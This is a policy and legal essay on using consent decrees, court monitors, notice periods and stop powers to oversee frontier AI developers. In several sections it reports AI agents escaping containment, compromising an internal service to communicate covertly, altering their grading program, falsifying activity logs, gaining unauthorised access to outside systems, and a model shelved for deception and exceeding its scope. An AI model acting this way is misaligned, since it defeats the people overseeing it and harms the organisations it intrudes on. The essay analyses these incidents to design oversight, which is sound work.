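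The lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. In April, a separate study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The evidence therefore supports acceleration fairly well but doesn't establish its exact speed.

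At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress during a 455-day wait as it used to make in about two and a half years. The equivalent would be about 1.6 years at 1.3 times the earlier pace, roughly the low end of METR's estimate, and about 3.7 years at three times, roughly the high end. Even 1.6 years is a long time for a safety test to go without review.

The pace has also surprised professional forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. Lawyers who set deadlines for a five-year decree should expect to get them wrong too, and should include a date for revising them.

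Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's estimate that developers' methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress depends equally on the square root of each. Doubling the rate of improvement with the same experiments would take four times as much work, and tripling it nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times as much work. This is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, though METR's research suggests that people are poor judges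 of this kind of speed-up.

If Cotra is roughly right, the developer's tools now let each of its researchers do about ten days' work in a day. A monitor's team without comparable tools would be much slower, and would fall further behind as the developer's tools improved.

### Two months to understand a warning

Tight deadlines can't solve the whole problem, because a company may take months to understand what its own staff have seen. The July attack on Hugging Face followed signs of trouble in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents used an internal service that month to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and agents compromised the service, which led to an outage in early July.

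A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its own account in September, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the message board the agents had created there, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

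OpenAI's engineers had far better access than most monitors could expect, so a monitor reading the same records in May might have done no better. A monitor could have had more success by checking where OpenAI's safeguards were running. According to OpenAI's technical report, safeguards the company already used in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. A monitor could have found that they didn't cover these tests without having to understand the agents' messages.

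Anthropic had a similar problem, because its records contained evidence of security incidents that nobody had looked for. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

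### Ways to shorten the wait

A decree could shorten these delays in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Main cost | What could still outrun it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident staff | Scarce people, who may grow close to the company | Decisions that many teams make at once |
| Notice before training or release | Delay, and early disclosure of the company's plans | Late changes to the model |
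| Live access to records | Security risks, and too much to read | A warning that nobody recognises |
| Reports triggered by events | False alarms, and disputes over what counts | An event that no trigger describes |
| Review of the process instead of each model | Less certainty about any one model | A new danger that the process doesn't look for |
| AI-assisted review | Mistakes, and reliance on a strong reviewing model | A model more capable than the reviewer |

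Resident staff would save the weeks that visitors spend learning a company's systems and arranging interviews. They might hear about strange network traffic on the day an engineer noticed it. But working closely with a company can create conflicts of interest. During the assessment at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A small resident team also can't attend every meeting where employees decide to continue a training run or give more colleagues access to a model.

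A notice period gives the monitor time by making the developer wait. Ten days' notice before each release would take up about a fifth of the average gap between OpenAI's models in the table, but more than a third of the 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Much of the review could happen while the developer was preparing the release anyway, but the last checks could only be done on the final model.

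Outside evaluators already work around this problem by testing near-final versions, as Apollo did with both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The gap between versions in the Friday case is a more extreme form of a fairly ordinary one. A decree could let the monitor run the slow tests on a near-final version and then repeat a short set on the exact file due for release. In the Friday case, ten days' notice would probably have exposed the old test results the week before. If the developer changed the model again after giving notice, the monitor would have to restart the short tests.

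Notice before training would delay the developer less, since preparing a large run takes weeks anyway. The monitor couldn't yet test the model, but it could check the plan, the barriers between the agents and the internet, and how the developer would watch the run. The developer would have to reveal its plans unusually early, and the monitor couldn't know what abilities might appear partway through training.

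Live access would spare the monitor from requesting each record and waiting for it, but nobody would have time to read them all. At five minutes each, Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts would take one person 11,750 hours to read, or about six years of full-time work. The monitor would have to read a sample or use software to choose which transcripts to read first. A constant connection to a developer's records would also be an attractive way in for a thief.

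Event triggers would direct attention to the records that matter most, provided the decree defines the events by what staff can observe. A duty to report, within two business days, any network connection that a test wasn't supposed to make might have helped in May. A duty to report "any serious loss of control" would not have, because the engineers didn't yet know the traffic was serious. Reporting every unexpected connection would also produce many reports about harmless mistakes, and staff who have seen fifty of those may not look closely at the next one. The decree could let the developer group routine cases, as long as it kept explaining what caused them.

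Another approach is to review how the company makes decisions rather than examine most individual models. METR (2025) planned periodic assessments of each developer as a whole, which would stay relevant for longer than a report on one model. A monitor could check every three months whether the company tests the right version, watches all its internal agents and responds to warnings. This especially suits the safeguards gap at OpenAI, which could have affected many models. But a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model, especially if nobody knew how to test for the danger. Process reviews should therefore supplement short tests of each model.

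### Using AI to review AI

The monitor will almost certainly need AI to help with the reading. For example, software could search every transcript for attempts to reach the internet and pass suspicious ones to a person. This would also narrow the gap in working speed that Cotra describes.

METR (2026) reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on software tasks and another model reviewed their actions to flag agents that were also pursuing a different task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on its capability relative to the agent's. METR also measured how much seeing the agent's written reasoning helped the reviewer.

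The model best able to review a developer's newest model may be another of that developer's models, but it might have the same faults. A rival's model would be more independent, but it might be weaker, and the developer would object to sending its secrets to a competitor's servers. The monitor could run an older model from the same developer and an open model on secure computers, then compare their results, though both could still miss the same problem.

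The records may also be false. According to the UN panel, agents in the OpenAI incident altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. A reviewing model would need logs that the agents could not change, and the monitor would need to plant known violations regularly to measure what share the reviewing model caught. If that share fell after a developer released a new model, the monitor would at least know that its automated review was no longer keeping up.

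### Publishing the time to build and the time to check

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that developers publish two figures for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, would run from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second, time to check, would be how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. The review would cover what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

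They call the second figure time to check, not time to understand, because a team can finish a planned review and still be wrong. They compare the two figures to reveal what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or releases the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. They don't think checking has to take less time than building.

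The available figures allow only a rough comparison. METR took eleven weeks to assess one question about Anthropic, while OpenAI released a model about every seven weeks in the first half of the year. But METR was studying the pace of research, not a single model, and developers can work on several models at once, so building one can take longer than the gap between releases. Publishing the actual figures would allow a better comparison.

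A developer could easily manipulate both clocks. It could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it left out the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor keep both clocks, retain the original timestamps and publish any change to the counting rules. The monitor could fill this role under a decree.

The proposal also includes a rule, published in advance, on what the developer must finish before its next major step. This rule is more useful to a court than the clocks, because a judge can enforce a condition more easily than a ratio. A decree might bar the developer from starting a training run above a certain size until it had explained every open incident from the previous model, or until a named executive had accepted the remaining uncertainty in writing. Under such a decree, the unexplained traffic in May could have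 delayed the next large run, if someone had recorded it as an incident.

The written exception would need limits, since an executive could otherwise sign for everything. The monitor could publish how many open incidents the company had accepted without an explanation and how long each had been open. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a binding rule would disadvantage the first company to adopt it, so for now they ask developers only to publish their figures and their rule. A decree would impose that disadvantage on one developer, which would have good reason to ask for conditions it could meet quickly.

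### Actions that take minutes

No reporting schedule can keep up with the agents themselves. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and agents can take many steps while a person reads one alert. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the situation to a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to decide during a panic.

A decree could require similar automatic limits on training and internal use. If an agent reached a forbidden network or switched off its monitoring, the developer's systems would pause the run and preserve the records. The monitor would test those limits before the run began and whenever staff changed them, by planting violations that the operators didn't expect. Some pauses would be unnecessary and would waste expensive computing time. The developer would also need to require engineers to explain an alarm before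 restarting a run, or they could repeat OpenAI's mistake of wiping the message board and carrying on.

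## Disputes, enforcement and the power to stop a release

An automatic limit can halt a run, but someone still has to decide whether the developer has broken its decree. In the Friday case, the monitor thinks that testing a three-week-old version was a breach, and the engineers think it made no difference. A decision is most useful if it comes before the release.

### From objection to contempt

The monitor would first send the developer a written objection that states the duty at issue and the evidence for the objection. Many disputes should end there, because the developer can run a missing test or produce a record that the monitor hadn't seen.

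Court orders often require the parties to talk before anyone files a motion. In a concurring opinion to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), Judge Jesse Furman described how Apple could complain about its monitor. Apple had ten days to raise an objection with the plaintiffs, and either side could go to the judge if they couldn't resolve it in good faith. Furman thought the process sensible and criticised Apple for hardly using it. For example, Apple believed the monitor had to wait 90 days before starting his inquiries, but it told the judge only when the 90 days were nearly over.

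Ten days is a reasonable deadline for a dispute about fees, but a safety decree would need to give the developer only hours to answer. In the Friday case, the model would have been public for about a week by the time a ten-day deadline passed.

If the developer doesn't give way, the monitor notifies the government, which decides whether to file a motion. Its lawyers could ask the judge to order the developer to run the tests before releasing the model. If there is no time for a full hearing, they could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can sign the same day. The judge would consider whether the government is likely to win, whether irreparable harm would follow without the order, how much the order would hurt the developer, and whether it would serve the public interest.

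The main evidence would be the monitor's statement and the two file fingerprints. When Apple's monitor let the government file his statement, the Second Circuit objected to how it was filed, not to its content. A decree should therefore require the monitor to file findings directly with the court and send them to both sides at the same time. It should also let the judge treat the findings as evidence, which Microsoft's decree did not. The developer could then cross-examine the monitor and call its own engineers as witnesses.

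If the developer ignores the decree or the judge's order, the plaintiff can ask the court to hold the developer in contempt. In a federal civil contempt case, the plaintiff must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. California's state courts generally treat contempt as quasi-criminal and require the still higher standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

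The plaintiff can prove every fact and still lose if the term is unclear. Under the *Taggart* rule on fair doubt, a judge who thinks the monitor's interpretation of "adequate testing" is somewhat better than the developer's might still have to refuse a finding of contempt. The judge could clarify the term for future releases, but the developer would face no penalty for the one it had already made. This protects the developer only if its reading is objectively reasonable, so a sincere but far-fetched one wouldn't help.

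Contempt also works better before a release than after it. In *Cobell v. Norton*, Ginsburg (2003) explained for the federal appeals court in Washington that civil contempt usually pressures someone into obeying an order and ends when they comply. A penalty for a completed breach is criminal, whatever the trial judge calls it, and requires a wrongful state of mind and, ordinarily, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The trial judge had held two Interior Department officials in civil contempt. The appeals court treated the contempt as criminal because the judge was reprimanding them for past conduct, and overturned it.

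If a developer released an untested model on its own servers, the judge could fine it daily until it took the model offline and tested it. If the developer had published the weights, it could no longer comply, so a fine would mostly be punishment. Civil contempt can also compensate a plaintiff for losses, but a state might struggle to show any. The parties could partly avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a payment for each breach, which the judge could enforce as a term of the settlement.

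### How much power a monitor can hold

A monitor with the power to stop a release wouldn't have to wait for any of this, but courts are wary of giving an appointee so much authority. *Rule 53. Masters*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lists what a federal judge may appoint a special master to do, unless a statute provides otherwise. A master may perform duties that the parties consent to. Without consent, a master may hold certain trial proceedings in limited circumstances, or handle pretrial or post-trial matters that the available judges can't deal with effectively and in time. Checking compliance with a judgment fits that last category fairly well, but deciding when a company may release a product doesn't.

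In *Cobell*, a case about the Interior Department's mismanagement of trust accounts it held for Native Americans, the trial judge eventually went further without the department's consent. In 2001 the judge appointed Joseph Kieffer as court monitor for at least a year, with the department's agreement. Kieffer could review all of the department's work on reforming the accounts and report on anything he considered pertinent. He also attended internal meetings. When his term came up for renewal, the department asked for narrower limits, but the judge reappointed him without accepting all of them.

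The appeals court reversed the reappointment. It held that a judge has no inherent power to impose a monitor with such extensive duties when a party substantially objects. Ginsburg wrote that Kieffer had become "something like a party himself", and contrasted his role with that of the special master in *Ruiz v. Estelle*, a 1982 case about Texas prisons. The master in *Ruiz* had unlimited access to the prisons and their records and could interview staff in confidence, but he could not direct officials to take or refrain from any specific action to achieve compliance. A master with the same powers at an AI developer could inspect almost everything but could not stop a release, because that would mean directing the developer to refrain from a specific action.

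*Cobell* was a narrow ruling, and part of the objection was that a judge's agent was interfering with the executive branch. A company can't make that argument, but it could rely on the court's broader point that American courts normally resolve disputes the parties bring to them and do not send out their own investigators. In Apple's case, the Second Circuit read the monitor's task narrowly and also held him to judges' ethical rules, which forbid improper private communications with one side. The trial judge had proposed monthly private briefings with the monitor but dropped the idea when Apple objected.

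A developer could agree to a monitor with the power to stop a release even if no judge could have imposed one. In *Cobell*, Ginsburg wrote that courts have no occasion to interfere when the parties agree to a wide-ranging monitor. Consent may also affect how much a company cooperates. The Second Circuit thought the Apple monitor expected more cooperation than Apple was willing to give because all his earlier assignments had come from settlements.

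The agreement would need careful wording because consent to a monitor can expire. The Interior Department agreed to a monitor for a limited term, and the appeals court found it absurd to treat that as permanent consent. A safety decree should appoint the monitor for as long as the duties last and let the judge name a replacement without the developer's renewed consent.

It would also be safer to write the stop as the developer's own promise not to release a model while a valid objection is pending. The monitor's objection would then trigger that duty, much as a high test score would, and the judge would make the final decision. Someone other than the monitor should handle the hearing. After reappointing Kieffer as monitor, the trial judge in *Cobell* also made him a special master, and the appeals court vacated the special master appointment because he had already formed opinions about what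 the department should do.

### Three designs for the Friday release

The parties could give the monitor more or less power over a release. In the middle row, five business days is only an illustration.

| Design | What happens on Friday | Cost if the monitor is wrong | Cost if the monitor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor only reports | The release goes ahead unless a judge has issued an emergency order | Usually little more than legal fees | The public may face a dangerous model before a judge acts |
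| An objection delays the release for five business days | The release waits until Wednesday, or until the judge rules | A few lost days | A few lost days, unless the judge is too slow or makes a mistake |
| The monitor has stop authority, subject to appeal | The release waits until the monitor or the judge lifts the stop | Possibly weeks of delay | The delay needed to fix the problem |

If the monitor can only report, the plaintiff's lawyers have to understand the problem on Wednesday, write a motion overnight and reach a judge on Thursday. They might manage it if the decree required tests of the exact file, since comparing the fingerprints would show the breach in a few minutes. If it required only "adequate testing", the developer's engineers would swear that the last round of training was trivial, and many judges would hesitate to block a major launch on two days' notice. A developer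 can withdraw a released model from its own servers, but someone may already have used it to plan an attack.

With an automatic delay, the developer could not release the model until the following Wednesday, about when the new tests would finish. The judge might then have test results to consider instead of competing predictions. If the engineers were right, the release would be five days late. The delay should end automatically unless the judge extends it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for outside supervisors: a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

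Both sides could abuse an automatic delay. The developer might withhold the test results until the five days were over, so time the monitor spends waiting for evidence the decree requires should not count. The monitor might raise one objection after another, so a second delay for the same version should need the judge's permission.

If a monitor could stop a release, the developer would have to go to court to challenge the decision. In the Friday case, the new tests would probably settle the argument before an appeal did. But no quick test can settle some disputes, such as whether a model hid its abilities from its evaluators, and a stop could then last for weeks. A monitor who expected to be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay would have reason to keep the stop in place.

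A supervisor may also fail by not acting forcefully enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They propose recording when a supervisor decides not to act as well as when it orders a stop. They would also let it stop only actions on a short published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

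Whether a stop is worth its cost depends partly on how long it lasts. As a rough illustration, suppose each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $20 million (an invented figure), so a five-day delay costs $100 million. If the only danger were a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, the property-damage threshold in SB 53, the delay would be worth its cost if it had more than a 10 percent chance of preventing the disaster. For a $10 billion disaster, the chance would need to exceed 1 percent. A three-week stop would cost $420 million, and the required chances would rise to 42 percent and 4.2 percent.

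The calculation leaves out deaths and who bears the losses. The developer bears most of the losses from a delay, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so the developer has reason to take more risk than the public would accept. An automatic delay looks like the best design for most releases because it does fairly little harm when the monitor is wrong. The case for full authority to stop a release is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since no later ruling could get them back.

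### Whether a judge could rule on the risk

A critic could object that all of these designs leave the decision to a judge who isn't competent to make it. The judge might have to say whether a model has a 1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance of contributing to thousands of deaths, when nothing similar has happened before and the experts disagree. Some judges would defer to the company because its engineers know the model best, and others would side with the monitor to avoid being responsible for a catastrophe, but neither group would be assessing the risk.

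Judges can get technical help. An early edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* described judges appointing special masters for complex cases, though it was unclear at the time whether difficult scientific evidence alone justified an appointment. But an adviser can only explain the disagreement to the judge, and can't resolve it if researchers can't yet determine how dangerous a model is.

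In many disputes, the judge would only have to decide whether the developer had kept to the tests, thresholds and deadlines the parties agreed on when they settled, and wouldn't have to assess the danger. A judge can compare two fingerprints, or see that a score of 43 percent is above a limit of 40 percent, without knowing any biology.

OpenAI has announced some steps that a court could enforce in this way. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its August procedures gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the training run or evaluation immediately. A judge could check compliance with such a rule from the times in the logs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any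 frontier reinforcement learning run. A judge could easily check whether that documentation existed when a run resumed, but would find it much harder to decide whether it was convincing. OpenAI itself treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

Agreed thresholds don't remove the scientific uncertainty, however, because the parties still face it when they choose the numbers, and they may choose badly. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. There will also be dangers that nobody thought to list. For those, the decree could let the monitor impose the short delay by giving written reasons, and limit the judge to deciding whether those reasons were reasonable. Courts often review expert agencies' decisions in roughly this way. The judge would still need to understand the dispute but would not have to resolve the scientific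 question.

### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 is good evidence against another argument a developer might make, that stopping is impractical once a training run or product launch is under way. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. On September 26, it announced another pause, which covered training and evaluation of its newest models and any use of them with software tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked this pause to an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in a restricted training environment reached the internet.

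OpenAI also cancelled a launch because of test results, despite being in a highly competitive market. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

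The September incident gives less reason for confidence that OpenAI can stop a run promptly. An alert went off after 15 minutes, but the planned automatic stop failed, and OpenAI staff were unsure whether to pause the run. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under the August procedures, they should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert unless they could show the alert was false.

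OpenAI has since improved the controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company can now stop the model output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. A stop ordered by an outsider would depend on the same controls, so the monitor should test them regularly and without warning.

None of this shows that a developer would accept an outsider's decision. OpenAI chose the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, paused training because its own people agreed that it should, and decided when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its main safety document at the time of the August pause. Anyone who could have overruled its managers, including the board-level Safety and Security Committee, was also part of OpenAI's own governance.

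An outsider's power to stop a release matters when the company disagrees. Its engineers would then defend the release instead of looking for problems with it, and its lawyers would look for exceptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract is least binding when the stakes are highest, because a company facing a stop that threatens years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. A court order is harder to escape. Under the federal rules, it also binds the company's officers and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps the company disobey it. Moving a project to a foreign affiliate could still lead to long disputes over how far the judge's authority extends.

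### Changing or ending the decree

A developer that considers a duty obsolete can ask the judge to change it. Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if the party has satisfied the judgment, if a court has reversed an earlier judgment it was based on, or if applying it in future would no longer be fair. The last ground would matter most for an AI decree. The developer would have to keep obeying the duty while the judge considered the request.

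In *Rufo*, officials in Boston had agreed in a consent decree to build a jail with one inmate in each cell. The number of inmates then grew faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Supreme Court rejected an older test that required a "grievous wrong" and adopted a more flexible one that required a significant change. A change might qualify if it made compliance much more burdensome, the decree unworkable or enforcement harmful to the public. But a party ordinarily can't rely on events it anticipated when it signed.

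That last rule could cause trouble for a developer, because everyone who signs an AI decree in 2026 expects models to improve and tests to become outdated. The plaintiff could reply that nothing unforeseen had happened, and could say the same if a rival released a model with weaker safeguards. A new statute that made one of the duties unlawful would be a much stronger reason to change the decree. The parties could avoid many of these arguments by agreeing to review the tests every six months and to have a technical expert recommend replacements if they disagree.

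*Horne v. Flores* (2009) is more favourable to defendants. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had won a ruling that the state was failing students still learning English, and the trial court later focused on whether Arizona had increased its funding enough. The Supreme Court held that the lower courts should have asked whether the state was now complying with federal law in some other way. If a state has a lasting solution, it may be improper for a court to keep enforcing the old order.

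A developer could cite *Horne* to argue that a new safeguard achieved the decree's purpose better than the listed tests. The case is weaker support for a company than it looks, because much of the Court's reasoning concerned federal judges controlling state budgets and binding newly elected officials, and it did not involve a company that had negotiated its own duties. The developer would do better to rely mainly on *Rufo*, which several federal appeals courts have applied to private parties.

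The plaintiff can ask for changes too, as the government did when it wanted more time to supervise Microsoft. If both sides want the same change, a judge will usually approve it, so a new attorney general with less interest in AI could agree to end the decree early. The decree could make that harder to do quietly by requiring 30 days' public notice and a written opinion from the monitor before the judge decides.

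## Whether negotiated decrees could stand in for legislation

A statute covers every company that meets its definition and lasts until a legislature changes it, whereas a decree covers one company and can end early if both sides ask. But Congress hasn't passed a law on severe risks from frontier models. Attorneys general can sue under existing laws, so they could negotiate decrees without waiting for new legislation.

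### Regulation by settlement

Hardly anyone seems to have published a proposal for using negotiated decrees to impose safety duties on frontier developers. The Raine family and New Mexico asked for court monitors, but they were suing over harm to young people. The closest policy paper is the Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026), which recommends spending money from technology settlements on independent researchers, digital literacy and enforcement. That money could help pay for future monitors, but the paper contains little about what a developer should have to do.

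Privacy law offers a better-developed argument. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements had come to function like case law. Few companies fought the agency in court, but privacy lawyers studied each settlement to learn what the agency expected and advised their other clients accordingly. One AI developer's decree could show other developers which tests an attorney general considers adequate. They would be free to ignore it, however, and a company that refuses to settle may win in court, as LabMD did against the FTC.

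### What California and Delaware got from OpenAI

The nearest example, which involved no decree, is OpenAI's 2025 plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. In October, both agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets several safety conditions for OpenAI. When directors of the business decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the business develops and deploys models, and has an approval right that the two entities must write into a contract. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release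 of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may attend the business's board meetings but can't join the board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists essentially the same safety terms.

OpenAI already has a body that can order a halt, but it is made up of OpenAI's own nonprofit directors. Neither agreement provides for a court monitor. California's officials can meet senior managers every quarter. They can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not to examine a training run.

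OpenAI's memorandum with California is harder to get out of than an ordinary pledge, because the company can't end it without the state's written consent, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But no judge has entered its terms as an order, so California would have to win a claim under the agreement before it could threaten contempt.

The bigger weakness is that the memorandum gives the committee a power without specifying when to use it. In the Friday case, OpenAI would be complying with that paragraph whether the committee delayed the release until staff had tested the right version or did nothing.

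The committee has used its power at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. The testimony appears in a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose authors come from two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The campaign had criticised the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan.

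The review assessed 20 commitments using public information. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

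Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and the committee's members are part-time. It also could not determine whether the committee knew about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", which is the kind of decision the agreements were meant to cover.

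The campaign's argument is weaker when it treats the attack as a sign that directors may have put profit before the mission, since careful directors can also make mistakes. The eight presumptions are stronger evidence, because eleven months after the agreements outsiders still had to take 40 percent of the commitments largely on trust. A monitor with access to board papers and staff could probably have checked most of them within weeks.

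Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics had also asked what would keep the nonprofit independent of the company it controls. When the campaign published its review, Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026.

### The case for using decrees

An attorney general can negotiate a decree without a new statute and fit it to the company's actual failures. After the July attack, for example, a decree could order OpenAI to run the safeguards from its public products on every test and let a monitor check that it does, a requirement so specific that it would be hard to write into a law for the whole industry.

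Negotiating a decree can take longer than passing a statute. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled 34 months later. Delaware's review of OpenAI took just over a year, without a lawsuit. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. An attorney general may therefore secure a decree well before Congress passes a law, but after a state legislature does. The fastest decrees come from cases like the one over Meta's housing advertisements, where the two sides had negotiated before the lawsuit began.

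Legislators could also use a decree to learn what works. After two years, a monitor could report how much the tests cost, how many releases they delayed and how often they found something the developer had missed. One company's experience might not apply to its rivals, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now. The decree would have to require that these figures be published, because legislators couldn't read them in a sealed report.

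### Reaching companies that nobody has sued

Judge Biedscheid's worry about binding one company applies to decrees too. A decree could make one developer safer but do little to protect the public if customers moved to less careful rivals.

The "industry-wide adoption" clause in Meta's settlement is meant to address this problem. It makes $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depend on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and, according to News From The States, whether each also agrees to pay the states about $5.3 billion. Meta pays the other $12.7 billion, about 70 percent of the total, whatever its rivals do.

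The states now have a strong reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, because success would bring in about $16 billion in all. But the clause gives the two companies no reason to agree. If they refuse, they keep their money and may gain some of Meta's teenage users, while Meta saves $5.3 billion. On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging them to join, but neither responded to questions from Fortune (2026). Only the threat of further lawsuits is likely to persuade them to join.

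The 1998 tobacco settlement used a stronger mechanism, giving states a financial reason to pass laws that reached companies outside the deal. Cigarette companies that joined could reduce their payments if they lost enough of the market to companies that hadn't. A state could protect its share of the payments by passing and enforcing a law that made the outside companies pay into escrow, and the states passed such laws.

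An AI decree could borrow from both. Part of the developer's payment could depend on whether a certain number of rivals accepted comparable testing duties, or on whether the state passed a law requiring them. The developer might also want an equal-treatment clause entitling it to any easier terms the state later gave a competitor. That clause would be risky for safety, since one lenient settlement could weaken every earlier one. It would be safer to make only the money depend on what rivals do and keep the safety duties in force regardless. Even then, a state would struggle to reach a foreign developer that publishes its models' weights and does no business in the state.

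### Leverage and money

California and Delaware may regain the leverage they had in 2025, because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to any material reduction in its special voting rights, while Google needs no comparable permission.

Against most developers, the leverage to negotiate a decree would have to come from what the company could lose at trial. Those potential losses usually depend on past harm, but a smaller failure can justify duties that would prevent a larger one. For example, the attack on Hugging Face gave California a case about how OpenAI tests its most capable models, although the attack was not a catastrophe.

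Officials might also accept weak duties in return for a record payment. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the other states' settlement with Meta was weaker than what his state had won in court, although New Mexico's judgment doesn't provide for an auditor and he has an obvious interest in favoring his own result. The Federation of American Scientists paper cites the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019. Facebook's share price rose after the announcement, and within a few years the FTC was trying to reopen the company's privacy orders over further alleged violations.

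A plaintiff with a large monetary claim can give up part of it in return for better access or a longer monitorship. To avoid trading away safety terms for a larger payment, a state could finish negotiating those terms, with advice from its own technical expert, before either side proposes a sum.

### Who is missing from the negotiation

Legislatures usually hold public hearings, but settlement talks happen in private between two sets of lawyers. AEI, a conservative think tank, reports criticisms that the Meta deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation" and that some of its terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. A company can waive many of its own rights in a settlement, which makes decrees useful to a state, but it shouldn't be able to waive the rights of its users or competitors.

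A judge's review only partly makes up for the public's absence from the negotiations. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) notes that the judge considers whether the negotiations were fair as well as the terms. But a fair negotiation can still produce a poor safety test, and the public usually can't enforce the resulting decree. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court said that people who are not parties to a consent decree can't enforce it, even if the parties meant it to benefit them.

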